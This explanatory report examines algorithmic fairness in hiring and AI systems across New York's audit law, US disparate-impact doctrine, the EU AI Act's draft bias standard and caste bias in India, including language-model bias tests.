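| **All women, and all advanced** | 60/120 = 50% | 1.00 |
| **Half women, and none of those women advanced** | 40/110 = 36% | 0.73 |
| **All women, and none advanced** | 40/120 = 33% | 0.67 |

Under the most pessimistic assumption, 70% of the impact ratios in the published audits could be below 0.8. If the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as everyone else, the figure would be 28%. Both figures are possible values, not likely ones. An employer can usually see how many of the missing applicants its tool advanced, so publishing that number would narrow the range.

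The rules forbid auditors to guess applicants' race or sex when the data is missing, but interviewees told Groves and colleagues that auditors often infer them from names. One client had no data on sex, so it assumed that half its applicants were women because about half the US population is.

Some audits may have little connection with how an employer hires. If an employer has too little data, the auditor can use invented test data, as 16% of the reports did. Gerchick and colleagues found test data in which the applicants' scores were randomly generated. Such scores tend to be similar for men and women even if the hiring tool is biased. Auditors can also pool data from several employers. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted reports on tools from the software company HireVue, and these reports seemed to share some results. A job seeker cannot tell from such a report how the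 tool affects applicants to a particular company, which may use its own cutoff.

### Enforcement

The department enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints, and it has received few. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, from June 2025, the commissioner told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources when the law passed. She promised to continue an "education-first approach".

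In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's first two years of enforcing the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% never reached the department. The low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were obeying the law. Applicants also have little reason to complain about a tool if nobody has told them an employer is using it.

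The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. These were possible breaches of the audit and disclosure rules, not evidence that 17 tools discriminated. According to the Comptroller, the department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

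The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It agreed to train staff, send complaints to the right place and, where appropriate, ask employers to demonstrate their tools. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the department had a new commissioner, Sam Levine, more money and staff, and a new research division. Levine previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, where he was known for aggressive enforcement. His early priorities include pricing, subscriptions and algorithmic decisions, and the law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Employers therefore have more reason to expect an investigation than they did in 2025, when Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law.

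### The federal dispute over disparate impact

The impact ratio is useful only if unequal results matter even when an employer applies the same rule to everyone. The US Supreme Court accepted that they do in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power had required workers to have a high school education or pass a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both excluded Black workers disproportionately. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled that the requirements violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which bans employment discrimination.

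Congress wrote this principle into Title VII in 1991. A claimant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the claimant can win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative that would reduce the disparity. New York's audits help only with the first step, because they contain no evidence on whether a tool picks good workers or whether a fairer tool would work as well.

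On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel told the EEOC that its guidelines on disparate impact, including the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, are unconstitutional (*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, 2026). The office objected to holding employers liable for unequal results without considering whether they probably intended to discriminate, but it did not reject all disparate-impact claims.

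The argument is that the Constitution promises equal treatment rather than equal outcomes. Almost every hiring requirement affects some group more than others, so almost every employer could face a claim. To protect themselves, employers will monitor the racial results of their decisions and adjust those decisions, which is itself racial discrimination. The government may not discriminate by race, so it may not push employers to do so.

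The Office's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). White firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, did better than others on a promotion exam, and the city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court ruled that discarding them violated Title VII, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a case. The Court left open whether disparate-impact law conflicts with the Constitution.

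The Office would keep disparate impact as a way to detect hidden intent. An employer would only have to show that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. The Office would presume that aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores are related to the job. The claimant would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity, and that an alternative would work as well without costing more. By contrast, the 1978 guidelines expect an employer whose selection process has an adverse impact to validate it with evidence. They list 34 essential items of documentation for one common type of validation study.

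Recent Supreme Court decisions give this argument some support. In a 2015 housing case, the Court accepted disparate-impact claims but warned that liability based only on a statistical disparity would raise serious constitutional questions. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), it limited part of the Voting Rights Act to cases where the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination.

*Griggs* is harder for the Office to explain. The Court ruled against the company despite the finding that it had no discriminatory intent, and wrote that Congress was concerned with "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". The Office replies that there was still a serious risk of such intent, because the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced the test on the day Title VII took effect.

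Two parts of the opinion are also hard to reconcile. The Office says that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. But it would also allow claims against employers who refuse an equally effective practice with less disparate impact. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.6 might find another tool that works just as well and has a ratio of 0.9. Switching tools because of the ratio could count as discrimination, but the employer's refusal to switch could also be used as evidence of discrimination.

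Law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson reject the opinion in an essay, the abstract of which is posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact*, 2026). They argue that Title VII does not require racial proportionality and that the Office offers no evidence that disparate-impact law forces employers to discriminate. They say disparate-impact law encourages employers to remove arbitrary barriers, and that this is consistent with the Constitution.

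They are right about proportionality, because an employer can lawfully keep a practice with unequal results if the practice is justified and no equally good alternative exists. The Office's point about pressure is more plausible. Nine of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed called the four-fifths rule a flawed target that they had to address to satisfy clients. But an employer can raise its ratio without choosing anyone by race, for example by dropping a useless question from an application form. And more than half of the published audits contained a ratio below 0.8, which would be surprising if employers were filling strict quotas.

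The opinion binds only the EEOC and is not a court ruling or a change in the law, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Individuals can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII and state law, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out. Some states are adding protections. Illinois has banned the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

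Local Law 144 also remains in force, because it is a city law and requires only disclosure. But it relied partly on employers' fear of the EEOC, and that fear was fading before June 2026. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) notes that a presidential order in April 2025 told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The administration has since taken a similar view, in its rules on neutral language models, of adjusting results by group. A low ratio in a New York audit is now more likely to lead to a private lawsuit than to a federal investigation.

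### Equal treatment or attention to results

Suppose a hiring tool marks down applicants with long commutes because they tend to leave the job slightly sooner, and it therefore rejects most applicants from a mainly Black district on the edge of the city. Someone who understands fairness as equal treatment will object only if the business reason is a pretext, because the same rule applies to everyone. People who also care about unequal results will ask whether keeping staff slightly longer justifies rejecting most of the district's applicants, and whether the employer could retain staff in some other way.

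Both would condemn an employer who chose the rule to keep Black people out, and both would let a hospital require a nursing licence, whatever the impact ratio. They disagree about rules that are only slightly useful and that nobody adopted out of prejudice.

Machine learning can produce many rules of this kind, because a model uses any pattern in the data that helps it predict the target variable. Nobody has to intend the result, and apparently nobody intended the bias in the US hospital algorithm. A legal test for intent will therefore miss much of the harm these tools can do. Looking at results also has a drawback, because someone has to examine outcomes by race, and an employer who then changes the tool has made a decision partly because of race. People who care most about equal treatment object to that even when the new tool is just as good at finding workers.

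## The European standard on bias in AI systems

The European Union's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to look for bias and reduce it. High-risk systems include many of those used in employment, credit, education and welfare. Unlike New York's law, which prescribes the impact ratio for every hiring tool it covers, the Act does not name a measure or set a limit. The Act leaves the detail to technical standards, and a committee is still drafting the one on bias.

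### What Article 10 requires

Article 10 covers the data providers use to train and test a system. The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the text as amended in July 2026. Providers must examine their data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. They must take "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The data must also be "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors.

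Providers also have to address their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. Under this rule, the developer of the US hospital algorithm would have had to consider whether cost could represent medical need.

Words like "appropriate" and "sufficiently" are no easier to test than those in Lazo's list of fairness norms. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) notes that neither the Act nor EU data protection law specifies how to measure bias. That choice is left to providers, standards bodies and ultimately whoever interprets discrimination law.

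### What a harmonised standard does

Since 1985, EU product laws have set essential requirements and left the technical detail to European standards. The European Commission described the procedure in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. The Commission requests a standard, and a recognised standards organisation writes it. If the Commission finds the result satisfactory, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard with legal effect.

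If a provider follows a cited standard, the authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. A provider that doesn't follow the standard has to show in some other way that it complies. This presumption of conformity depends on publication in the Official Journal, as the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* explains, so a draft gives a provider no legal protection.

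Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, develop European standards for AI through their joint committee, JTC 21. National standards bodies appoint the committee's experts. European Commission officials attend as observers but do not vote or write the text.

The standards are late. The Commission asked for them in May 2023, and the two organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, give some reasons why AI is hard to standardise: its behaviour is partly random and depends on data, and methods for evaluating it are immature.

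In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the delay in preparing standards as one of the reasons. The rules for uses such as hiring and welfare will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

The Official Journal cited the first AI Act standard, on quality management, in October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that public consultation on the draft closed at the beginning of that year, so the remaining steps took about nine months. If consultation on the bias standard ends in early 2027 and the remaining steps take as long, the Journal would cite it in autumn 2027, weeks before the rules apply. Providers would have to design and test their systems largely from drafts.

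### The draft standard, prEN 18283

CEN and CENELEC opened the draft bias standard, prEN 18283, for public comment in October 2026. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, describes its main requirements. A provider has to:

1. identify the groups at risk, starting from the characteristics listed in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as sex, ethnic origin, language, disability and age
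2. choose a measure of bias for each risk and justify the choice
3. decide how large an error to tolerate before running the tests
4. record all of this in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the system's technical documentation.

Fixing the tolerance before measuring prevents a provider from seeing a gap of seven percentage points and then deciding that eight is acceptable, though the provider can still choose eight at the start.

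The project entry for prEN 18283 from DIN, the German standards body, confirms the draft's title and scope. It does not mention bias profiles or tolerances, so this section relies on Napolitano's account for those details, which the committee may still change after the consultation. According to DIN's summary, the standard covers bias in data and models, including bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". (A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as an employer.) This wording supports Napolitano's view that companies will strongly influence what counts as a problem.

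The committee may have left the choice of measure to providers partly because it had no agreed list to impose. In June 2025, James Davenport, who leads the working group responsible for the standard, presented an outline of an earlier version. It had sections on examples of bias, ways to assess it and methods to reduce it. He wrote "help welcomed" beside the section on measures (Davenport, 2025, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*).

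*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), which proposes "data bias profiles" for the Act, points out that Article 10 doesn't specify which biases make a model discriminatory or what evidence shows that a provider has done enough about them. The draft standard leaves much of the first question to the provider. It answers the second mostly with a procedure, in which the provider does enough by choosing, justifying, testing and recording.

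Napolitano also reports that the draft requires tests of a system's data and output but only recommends tests of its real-world outcomes. Amsterdam's Smart Check shows the risk of skipping the outcome tests. Its bias changed direction between the tests and the pilot, so a bias profile based on the tests would have warned the city about the wrong bias.

Some of the required tests need sensitive data, whose processing EU law restricts. To compare outcomes by ethnic origin or disability, a provider must know or estimate who belongs to each group. The AI Act makes an exception where processing is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and the 2026 amendment extends this exception to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk. In 2025, Davenport's group was not writing a standard for the exception, and he asked how anyone could standardise a phrase like "strictly necessary".

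### A bias profile for a CV-screening tool

Suppose a company sells a tool that shortlists applicants for jobs as shop managers. This is an invented extract from its bias profile:

| Group at risk | Suspected problem | Measure | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Women** | Most of the managers in the training data are men | Gap between the shares of qualified men and qualified women shortlisted | At most 5 percentage points |
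| **People over 50** | Past recruiters may have underrated older applicants | Selection rate of over-50s divided by that of younger applicants | At least 0.85 |
| **Disabled people** | The tool may mark down career gaps caused by illness | Pairs of CVs that are identical except for a one-year gap | Result differs in at most 1% of pairs |

The company has to justify each measure. To test how the tool treats women, it asked recruiters to reassess a sample of old CVs with the names removed, and it trusts their judgement of who was qualified. It does not trust the same recruiters' judgement of older applicants, so for them it compares selection rates, which do not depend on a record of who was qualified. Too few applicants declared a disability to compare rates usefully, so for disability it uses paired CVs.

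The company then tests the tool on 400 qualified men and 400 qualified women. The tool shortlists 320 of the men (80%) and 308 of the women (77%), a gap of three points. This is within the tolerance, but with a sample of this size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about three points in women's favour to almost nine points in men's.

According to Napolitano, the draft calls for tests to show that a system is acceptable, rather than a presumption that it is until someone proves otherwise. One way to apply this is to require the whole interval to fall within the tolerance. The tool then fails, because the true gap could easily be more than five points. With the same percentages from 4,000 qualified people of each sex, the interval would run from about one point to just under five, and the tool would pass. Under the opposite presumption, the tool would have passed on the smaller test, because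 that test gives no clear evidence of any gap.

This approach also avoids the impossible demand for certainty that ended Smart Check. Meeting a tolerance at a stated level of confidence is hard, but a provider with enough data can do it.

Another provider could choose different measures for the same job and reach a different verdict. Napolitano imagines 100 applicants from each of two groups, with 50 qualified people in one and 20 in the other. A tool that recommends 80% of the qualified people in each group, and nobody else, selects 40 and 16 applicants. It treats qualified people in both groups equally, but its impact ratio is 0.16 divided by 0.40, or 0.4. The employer would have to publish that figure in New York, while in Europe the provider could make equal treatment of qualified people its main measure and explain why. The draft acknowledges that a system cannot do best on every measure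 at once, so it has to allow some choices of this kind. A tester can check whether the tool meets the chosen tolerance, but it is much harder to judge whether the reasons for that choice are good enough.

### How European courts judge discrimination

European courts have no fixed statistical measure for deciding whether a rule discriminates. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics* explains that EU law recognises indirect discrimination where an apparently neutral rule puts people who share a protected characteristic at "a particular disadvantage" compared with others. The rule is still lawful if it has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. Courts must therefore decide whom to compare, whether the disadvantage is large enough to matter, and whether it is justified.

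In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), two British women challenged a rule that employees needed two years' service before they could claim unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition, an impact ratio of 0.89. The EU's Court of Justice thought these figures did not, on their face, show that considerably fewer women than men qualified, but said a smaller gap could be evidence of discrimination if it persisted for a long time. The House of Lords later found, by a majority, that the rule did disadvantage women but that the government had justified it.

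*CHEZ* (2015) concerned an electricity company in Bulgaria that put its meters about six metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district, too high for residents to read. Elsewhere it put them at normal height. The company said it placed the meters high to prevent tampering and theft. The Court held that a particular disadvantage does not have to be serious or obvious. It left the Bulgarian court to decide whether the company could have protected its network in a less restrictive way, and whether the harm to residents was out of proportion to the benefit.

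A bias profile can help a court assess the size of a disadvantage. Suppose the invented CV tool has a true gap of four points, and a woman sues an employer that rejected her. The provider compared all the men and women in its test data, but the court may decide to compare only those who applied to this employer, and the gap between them might be larger. A gap within the tolerance could also be unlawful if another tool found managers just as well and had no gap. The presumption of conformity would not settle the case, because it covers the AI Act's requirements and not the separate laws against discrimination.

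*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021) argues that EU law deliberately leaves judges to decide the comparison group, the size of the disadvantage and its justification case by case, so a developer cannot turn the law into a formula and build it into a system. To give judges more consistent statistics, the paper proposes a measure called conditional demographic disparity. It compares a group's share of the people rejected with its share of the people accepted, both overall and among people who are alike in some relevant way.

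For example, suppose 80 men and 20 women apply to a company for warehouse jobs, and it accepts half of each group. For office jobs, 20 men and 80 women apply, and it accepts a tenth of each group. Women are then 59% of those rejected but only 30% of those accepted, which looks like a serious disparity. The disparity disappears within each type of job, since women are 20% of both the rejected and the accepted for warehouse jobs, and 80% of both for office jobs. A judge still has to decide whether it is right to compare people within each type of job. It might not be if, for instance, the company had steered women towards the office jobs.

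Wachter and her co-authors give a persuasive account of what a court does, but a provider cannot wait for a judgment before releasing its product. A tolerance in a bias profile is best understood as the provider's estimate of what it can defend, made before anyone has complained.

Equality bodies, the public agencies that handle discrimination complaints, have already examined algorithms after release. Napolitano reports that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled in February 2025 that Facebook's delivery of job adverts was discriminatory, and that the French equality regulator reached the same conclusion that October. The campaign group Global Witness had placed adverts in France without targeting either sex. Facebook's algorithm showed adverts for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time, but showed adverts for mechanics to women only 6% of the time.

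Meta, which owns Facebook, replied that its algorithm finds the people most interested in an advert, just as a sports brand advertises in a sports magazine instead of a gardening one. This defence is weaker for jobs than for sports goods, because people who never see a vacancy cannot apply for it, and their past interests may reflect the jobs they thought were open to them. Under the draft standard, a provider could still try to defend a similar view of fairness in its bias profile.

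### The dispute over who writes the standard

Critics object that private committees are settling political questions. *Standardised bias?*, an article on European standards bodies and the AI Act, questions whether standards can resolve such matters and whether these bodies have the legitimacy to try. Corporate Europe Observatory, which investigates lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. The group asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the clients of any consultants among them, and the minutes of meetings.

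In its reply, the Commission defended industry's role, arguing that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes specialist knowledge and that companies are the main users of those specifications. This argument is partly persuasive. An employer or regulator cannot test whether a measure is "appropriate" until somebody defines the word more precisely, and the provider of a CV tool usually knows more about its data and likely errors than a legislator does. A single measure is also unlikely to suit both hiring and medical care. But expertise is a better reason to let a company explain which errors its tool makes than to let it decide how many of those errors applicants should accept.

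The Commission also disputed the claim of dominance. It cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts. This category is so broad that readers cannot tell how many of them represent people whom AI systems might harm. Outsiders cannot easily check either side's claim, because the Commission has no official statistics on the subject and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The committee's code of conduct also forbids participants to reveal one another's identity or affiliation in connection with much of what they learn.

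Trade unions and consumer groups take part, with EU funding. The EU gives the consumer organisation ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year for all its work on standards, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) €366,000. ETUC leads the AI committee's group on inclusiveness. When the committee circulated a working draft of the bias standard in March 2026, ETUC had five weeks to respond and proposed more guidance on how to mitigate bias. The Commission acknowledges that such organisations struggle with the cost and length of the process.

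Attempts to finish the standards sooner may make participation harder. In October 2025 the standards bodies asked for a small group of already active experts to complete six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that a new calendar also set strict time limits for resolving comments. An organisation with one specialist has more difficulty keeping up than a company with a standards department.

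The secrecy of the process is also in dispute. The Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The Commission argues that this does not extend to drafts and minutes, which have no legal effect, and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman replied that the Court had not decided whether the public interest also covers documents from the drafting process. In November the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in developing AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

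Elected bodies have some control over standards, since the European Parliament and member states can formally object to one after the Commission cites it. The Commission can also refuse to cite a standard. It has already decided that an existing international standard on AI management was unsuitable for the Act, partly because that standard used a different concept of risk.

The Commission's criteria may make the bias standard difficult to approve. Under these criteria, a harmonised standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests should be reproducible and objectively verifiable, but it should also avoid interpreting legal requirements. A fixed limit of five percentage points would prevent arbitrary choices, but it could amount to a private committee's interpretation of discrimination law. Letting each provider choose and justify a limit avoids that problem, but two providers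 could then run the same test on the same tool and reach opposite verdicts.

Napolitano's strongest criticism is that most providers of high-risk systems in areas like hiring will assess their own compliance with a standard, without an external audit. People evaluated with these systems will also have no right to know in advance which measure of fairness the provider chose or how much error it tolerates. Job applicants in New York can at least look for a published impact ratio, although few employers publish one.

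Equality bodies are in a better position than applicants because the AI Act gives authorities that protect fundamental rights access to documentation they need for their work. *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (2025), a guide from Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, explains how to use a system's technical documentation to look for bias in its data and performance. If the draft does not change, that documentation will include the bias profile. An investigator could then compare the provider's chosen measure with the disadvantage an applicant suffered, but only if the applicant suspects the tool and complains.

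## India: fairness where caste, language and access matter

Caste is a hereditary ranking of social groups that still influences whom people in India marry, what work they do and how others treat them. Brahmins, traditionally priests and teachers, rank highest. Dalits, whom other castes long called untouchable, rank lowest. Neither New York's audit law nor the list of characteristics behind the draft European standard mentions caste by name, so a company could follow either and never check for caste bias.

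In *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021) studied which assumptions fail when engineers apply Western fairness methods in India. The researchers, who worked at Google, interviewed 36 academics, activists, lawyers and other experts, 24 of them based in India. All 36 had spent at least ten years working with marginalised communities or on social justice. The researchers also examined Indian AI systems, policies and news coverage. They collected expert judgements and examples but did not measure how often each problem occurs.

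### Missing people and misleading records

Fairness tests assume that each record describes one person. Interviewees said this assumption often fails in India. Women borrow phones from relatives, so an app may record a woman's activity as a man's. In door-to-door surveys, the head of the household, usually a man, may answer for the women. Apps treat a phone number as an identity, but many people use several SIM cards or change their number often.

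Other people leave no record at all. In 2021 about half the population had no internet access, mainly women, people in rural areas and Adivasis (India's indigenous peoples). Access has improved, and *RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026) reports that India was ChatGPT's largest market by December 2025. But ChatGPT's 73 million daily users there were only about one in twenty Indians.

Suppose 200 men and 200 women in a district want a loan from a lender that takes applications only by phone app. 180 of the men and 90 of the women have their own phone. The lender approves half of each group's applications, so the women's impact ratio is a perfect 1. Yet 45% of the men who wanted a loan got one, compared with only 22.5% of the women.

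The lender's idea of a good borrower may also favour men. Some Indian lending apps treated calling one's parents daily and storing more than 58 contacts as signs of a good borrower. Many interviewees thought the designers had middle-class men in mind, although studies of small loans show that women repay reliably. One interviewee had found women borrowing in the names of male relatives because they expected the credit score to be biased. When these women repaid, the lender recorded the repayments under the men's names.

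### How a US audit can miss caste

Many Indian surnames reveal caste, so removing caste from a job application may not hide it. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026) tested whether language models could sort people into four official caste categories by name. Google's Gemini 3 Flash correctly identified 97.3% of people from the Scheduled Castes, the official category for Dalits, in records from the state of Bihar, where surnames such as Paswan and Dusadh are well-known caste markers. Among village heads in Rajasthan, whose names carry fewer markers, it identified 48%. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) reports a similar contrast, with 93.3% accuracy for Scheduled Castes in Bihar.

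Imagine that an employer in Bihar uses a hiring tool that has learned to favour certain surnames. An auditor tests it by sex and race, as New York requires. These are invented figures for 200 applicants:

| Group | Applicants | Shortlisted | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Men** | 100 | 44 | 44% |
| **Women** | 100 | 44 | 44% |
| **Asian** | 200 | 88 | 44% |
| **Dominant-caste surname** | 160 | 80 | 50% |
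| **Dalit surname** | 40 | 8 | 20% |

The impact ratio for women is 1. The auditor can't calculate a ratio by race, because American racial categories put every applicant in the same group. The auditor never calculates the ratio by caste, which is 0.4, half the 0.8 level below which American employers start to worry.

To include caste in an audit, the auditor would need to know each applicant's caste. Interviewees said that India's government and companies hold a lot of data but seldom publish it by group. The auditor could guess caste from surnames, as some New York auditors guess race, but this would work far better in Bihar than in Rajasthan. A list of people's inferred castes would also be dangerous if misused. Sambasivan and colleagues leave open what risks come with identifying caste in models.

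Religion, region, class, gender and disability are lines of disadvantage in India as well as caste, and each has its own proxies. A name or spending on beef can indicate religion. Facial features or a first language can reveal that someone comes from the north-east, whose people face racist abuse elsewhere in India. Some proxies that work in America are less reliable in India. Postcodes often contain both slums and expensive houses, and owning a motorbike can mark the richest household in a village but indicates little about wealth in Mumbai. Disadvantaged groups can also make up most of the population. Dalits, Adivasis and the "Other Backward Classes", a further official category, together account for about 65% of it in the figures that Sambasivan and colleagues use.

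Language adds another barrier. Many AI systems work in English, which only about 10% of Indians understand, and models often need more computation to handle the same text in an Indian language than in English.

People also struggle to get mistakes corrected. One interviewee described a blind passenger who wanted to pay for a taxi electronically. The driver insisted on cash and drove off, and the app offered no way to report him. Another said that when a central server stops welfare payments, people do not know what went wrong or whom to ask. Automation had removed many of the local officials and front-line workers who used to help with such problems. This complaint is about procedural justice, and limiting error rates would not resolve it.

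### Testing language models for caste bias

Since 2021, researchers have begun to measure some of what the interviewees described. In *ImplicitBBQ*, Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 language models which person in a prompt had some good or bad quality. The prompt hints at each person's identity without naming it, for example by mentioning that one person wears a janeu, a sacred thread associated with Brahmins. The correct answer is "unknown", because the prompt doesn't contain enough information to tell.

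The bias score runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no lean towards or against the stereotype. Suppose a model guesses on 80 of 100 questions, and 70 of those guesses fit the stereotype. The lean among its guesses is 2 × 70/80 − 1, or 0.75. Multiplying that by 0.8, the share of questions on which it guessed, gives a score of 0.6.

The eight open-weight models (those that anyone can download) averaged 0.60 on caste, 0.43 on economic status, 0.30 on age and 0.11 on religion. Adding an instruction to be fair and five worked examples to the prompt lowered the scores for gender, region, religion and economic status to 0.04 or less, but the caste score fell only to 0.23. Among the closed models, Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.23 on caste and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.15, both without these additions.

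One likely reason is that developers reduce the biases researchers measure. Seth, Choudhary and colleagues point out in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* that earlier work concentrated on identities such as race and gender. But the comparison is not quite even, because the caste questions came from a newer Indian question set, while the others came from a widely used American one that may have influenced how developers trained their models. Only ten people in India checked the caste hints, and the closed models were small, cheap versions.

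*Sima AIunty* (Naik, Kar and colleagues, 2026) tested caste bias in matchmaking with 200 anonymous profiles from the marriage site Shaadi.com, changing only the caste and income. Five models rated each profile from 1 to 10 for social acceptance, cultural compatibility and marital stability. Same-caste matches scored up to about 30% higher on average than matches between castes. Ratings fell as the distance between the partners in the caste hierarchy grew, and Dalits received an extra penalty. BharatGPT, adapted for Indian languages and culture, also rated Dalits lower. Ratings from Alibaba's small Qwen model varied much less by caste.

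These results are hard to interpret because the prompt specified the point of view of a 25-year-old of a given caste who "comes from a traditional family". A model could give a Dalit candidate a low score for social acceptance because it correctly predicts that such a family would object. But if a marriage site used the scores to decide whose profile to show, the model would be contributing to the prejudice it predicted.

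Nair and colleagues tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, on advice about money. In their 39,150 prompts, technology workers and graduates ask what salary, pay rise or fee to expect. Each set of prompts keeps the qualifications the same and changes one stated identity, such as caste, religion or disability. Across the models, answers for matched pairs differed by 20.2% on average, roughly the gap between an expected salary of 10 lakh rupees and one of 12.25 lakh (a lakh is 100,000).

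The 20.2% covers all six kinds of identity in the test, so it is not a measure of caste bias. It also ignores direction, so if a model advised a Dalit to ask for less than a Brahmin in one prompt and more in the next, the two gaps would add to the average instead of cancelling out. Erratic advice is still a problem for the person who gets the low number, but it differs from consistent discrimination.

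Some tests found little or no caste bias. *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) examined explanations that AI systems wrote for students. None of its 13 comparisons between caste categories for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS 20B showed a statistically significant difference. This may be because explaining a physics problem gives a model less opportunity to apply a caste stereotype than guessing who is clever does.

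Bias scores can also depend on the language of the test. *AmchiBias* (2026) tested five models on stereotypes about people in Goa, using a scale on which 50% means no preference for the stereotype. In English, caste scores ranged from 53.5% to 67.3%. In Konkani, a local language, three of the models scored between 43.6% and 51.5%. The models may not have recognised Konkani caste terms such as "Bamon" for Brahmin. A score near 50% can therefore reflect a lack of understanding rather than fairness, and a model that handles Konkani better might be more biased.

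*How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026), from the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, describes an audit that found a problem none of these scores measures. When asked to polish an email from "a Dalit researcher", Gemini deleted the word "Dalit". The writer had chosen to include the word, and many Dalits use it as a political identity, though someone who understands fairness as treating everyone alike might approve of the deletion. The audit gives examples without counts, so it cannot show how common they are.

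### Official guidance and reservation

India has no law that requires companies to run such tests. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) include fairness and equity among their seven principles. According to a document from the government's Press Information Bureau, developers should design and evaluate AI systems to avoid discrimination, "particularly against marginalised communities". Another principle, "innovation over restraint", gives responsible innovation priority over caution when other things are equal.

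The guidelines rely on existing laws for now rather than a new AI law, according to the film-industry site Creative First. Business Today's *How India is trying to balance innovation and safety* reports that the guidelines call for companies to adopt fairness norms voluntarily and set up ways for people to complain, and that they encourage audits and bias-detection tools. As of July 2026, India had no binding requirement to audit for caste bias, according to the Center for the Study of Organized Hate. An Indian developer therefore has even more freedom than a European one to choose a fairness measure, and has no duty to record the choice.

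Indian law is much more specific about outcomes than American law in one area, though. The constitution provides for reservation, under which public institutions set aside places for disadvantaged groups. Reservation began with Dalits and Adivasis, and national and state policies now also cover other disadvantaged castes, women, disabled people and some religious minorities. The quotas range from 30% to 80% of places, depending on the policy. Nearly everyone Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed brought up reservation as a way to make algorithms fairer.

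Suppose a public college has 100 places and reserves 15 for Scheduled Castes. It fills the other 85 with the highest-scoring applicants of any caste, four of whom are from Scheduled Castes. It then admits the next 15 applicants from Scheduled Castes, making 19 in all. The last person to get an open place scored 82, and the last to get a reserved place scored 74. An applicant from another caste who scored 80 is rejected.

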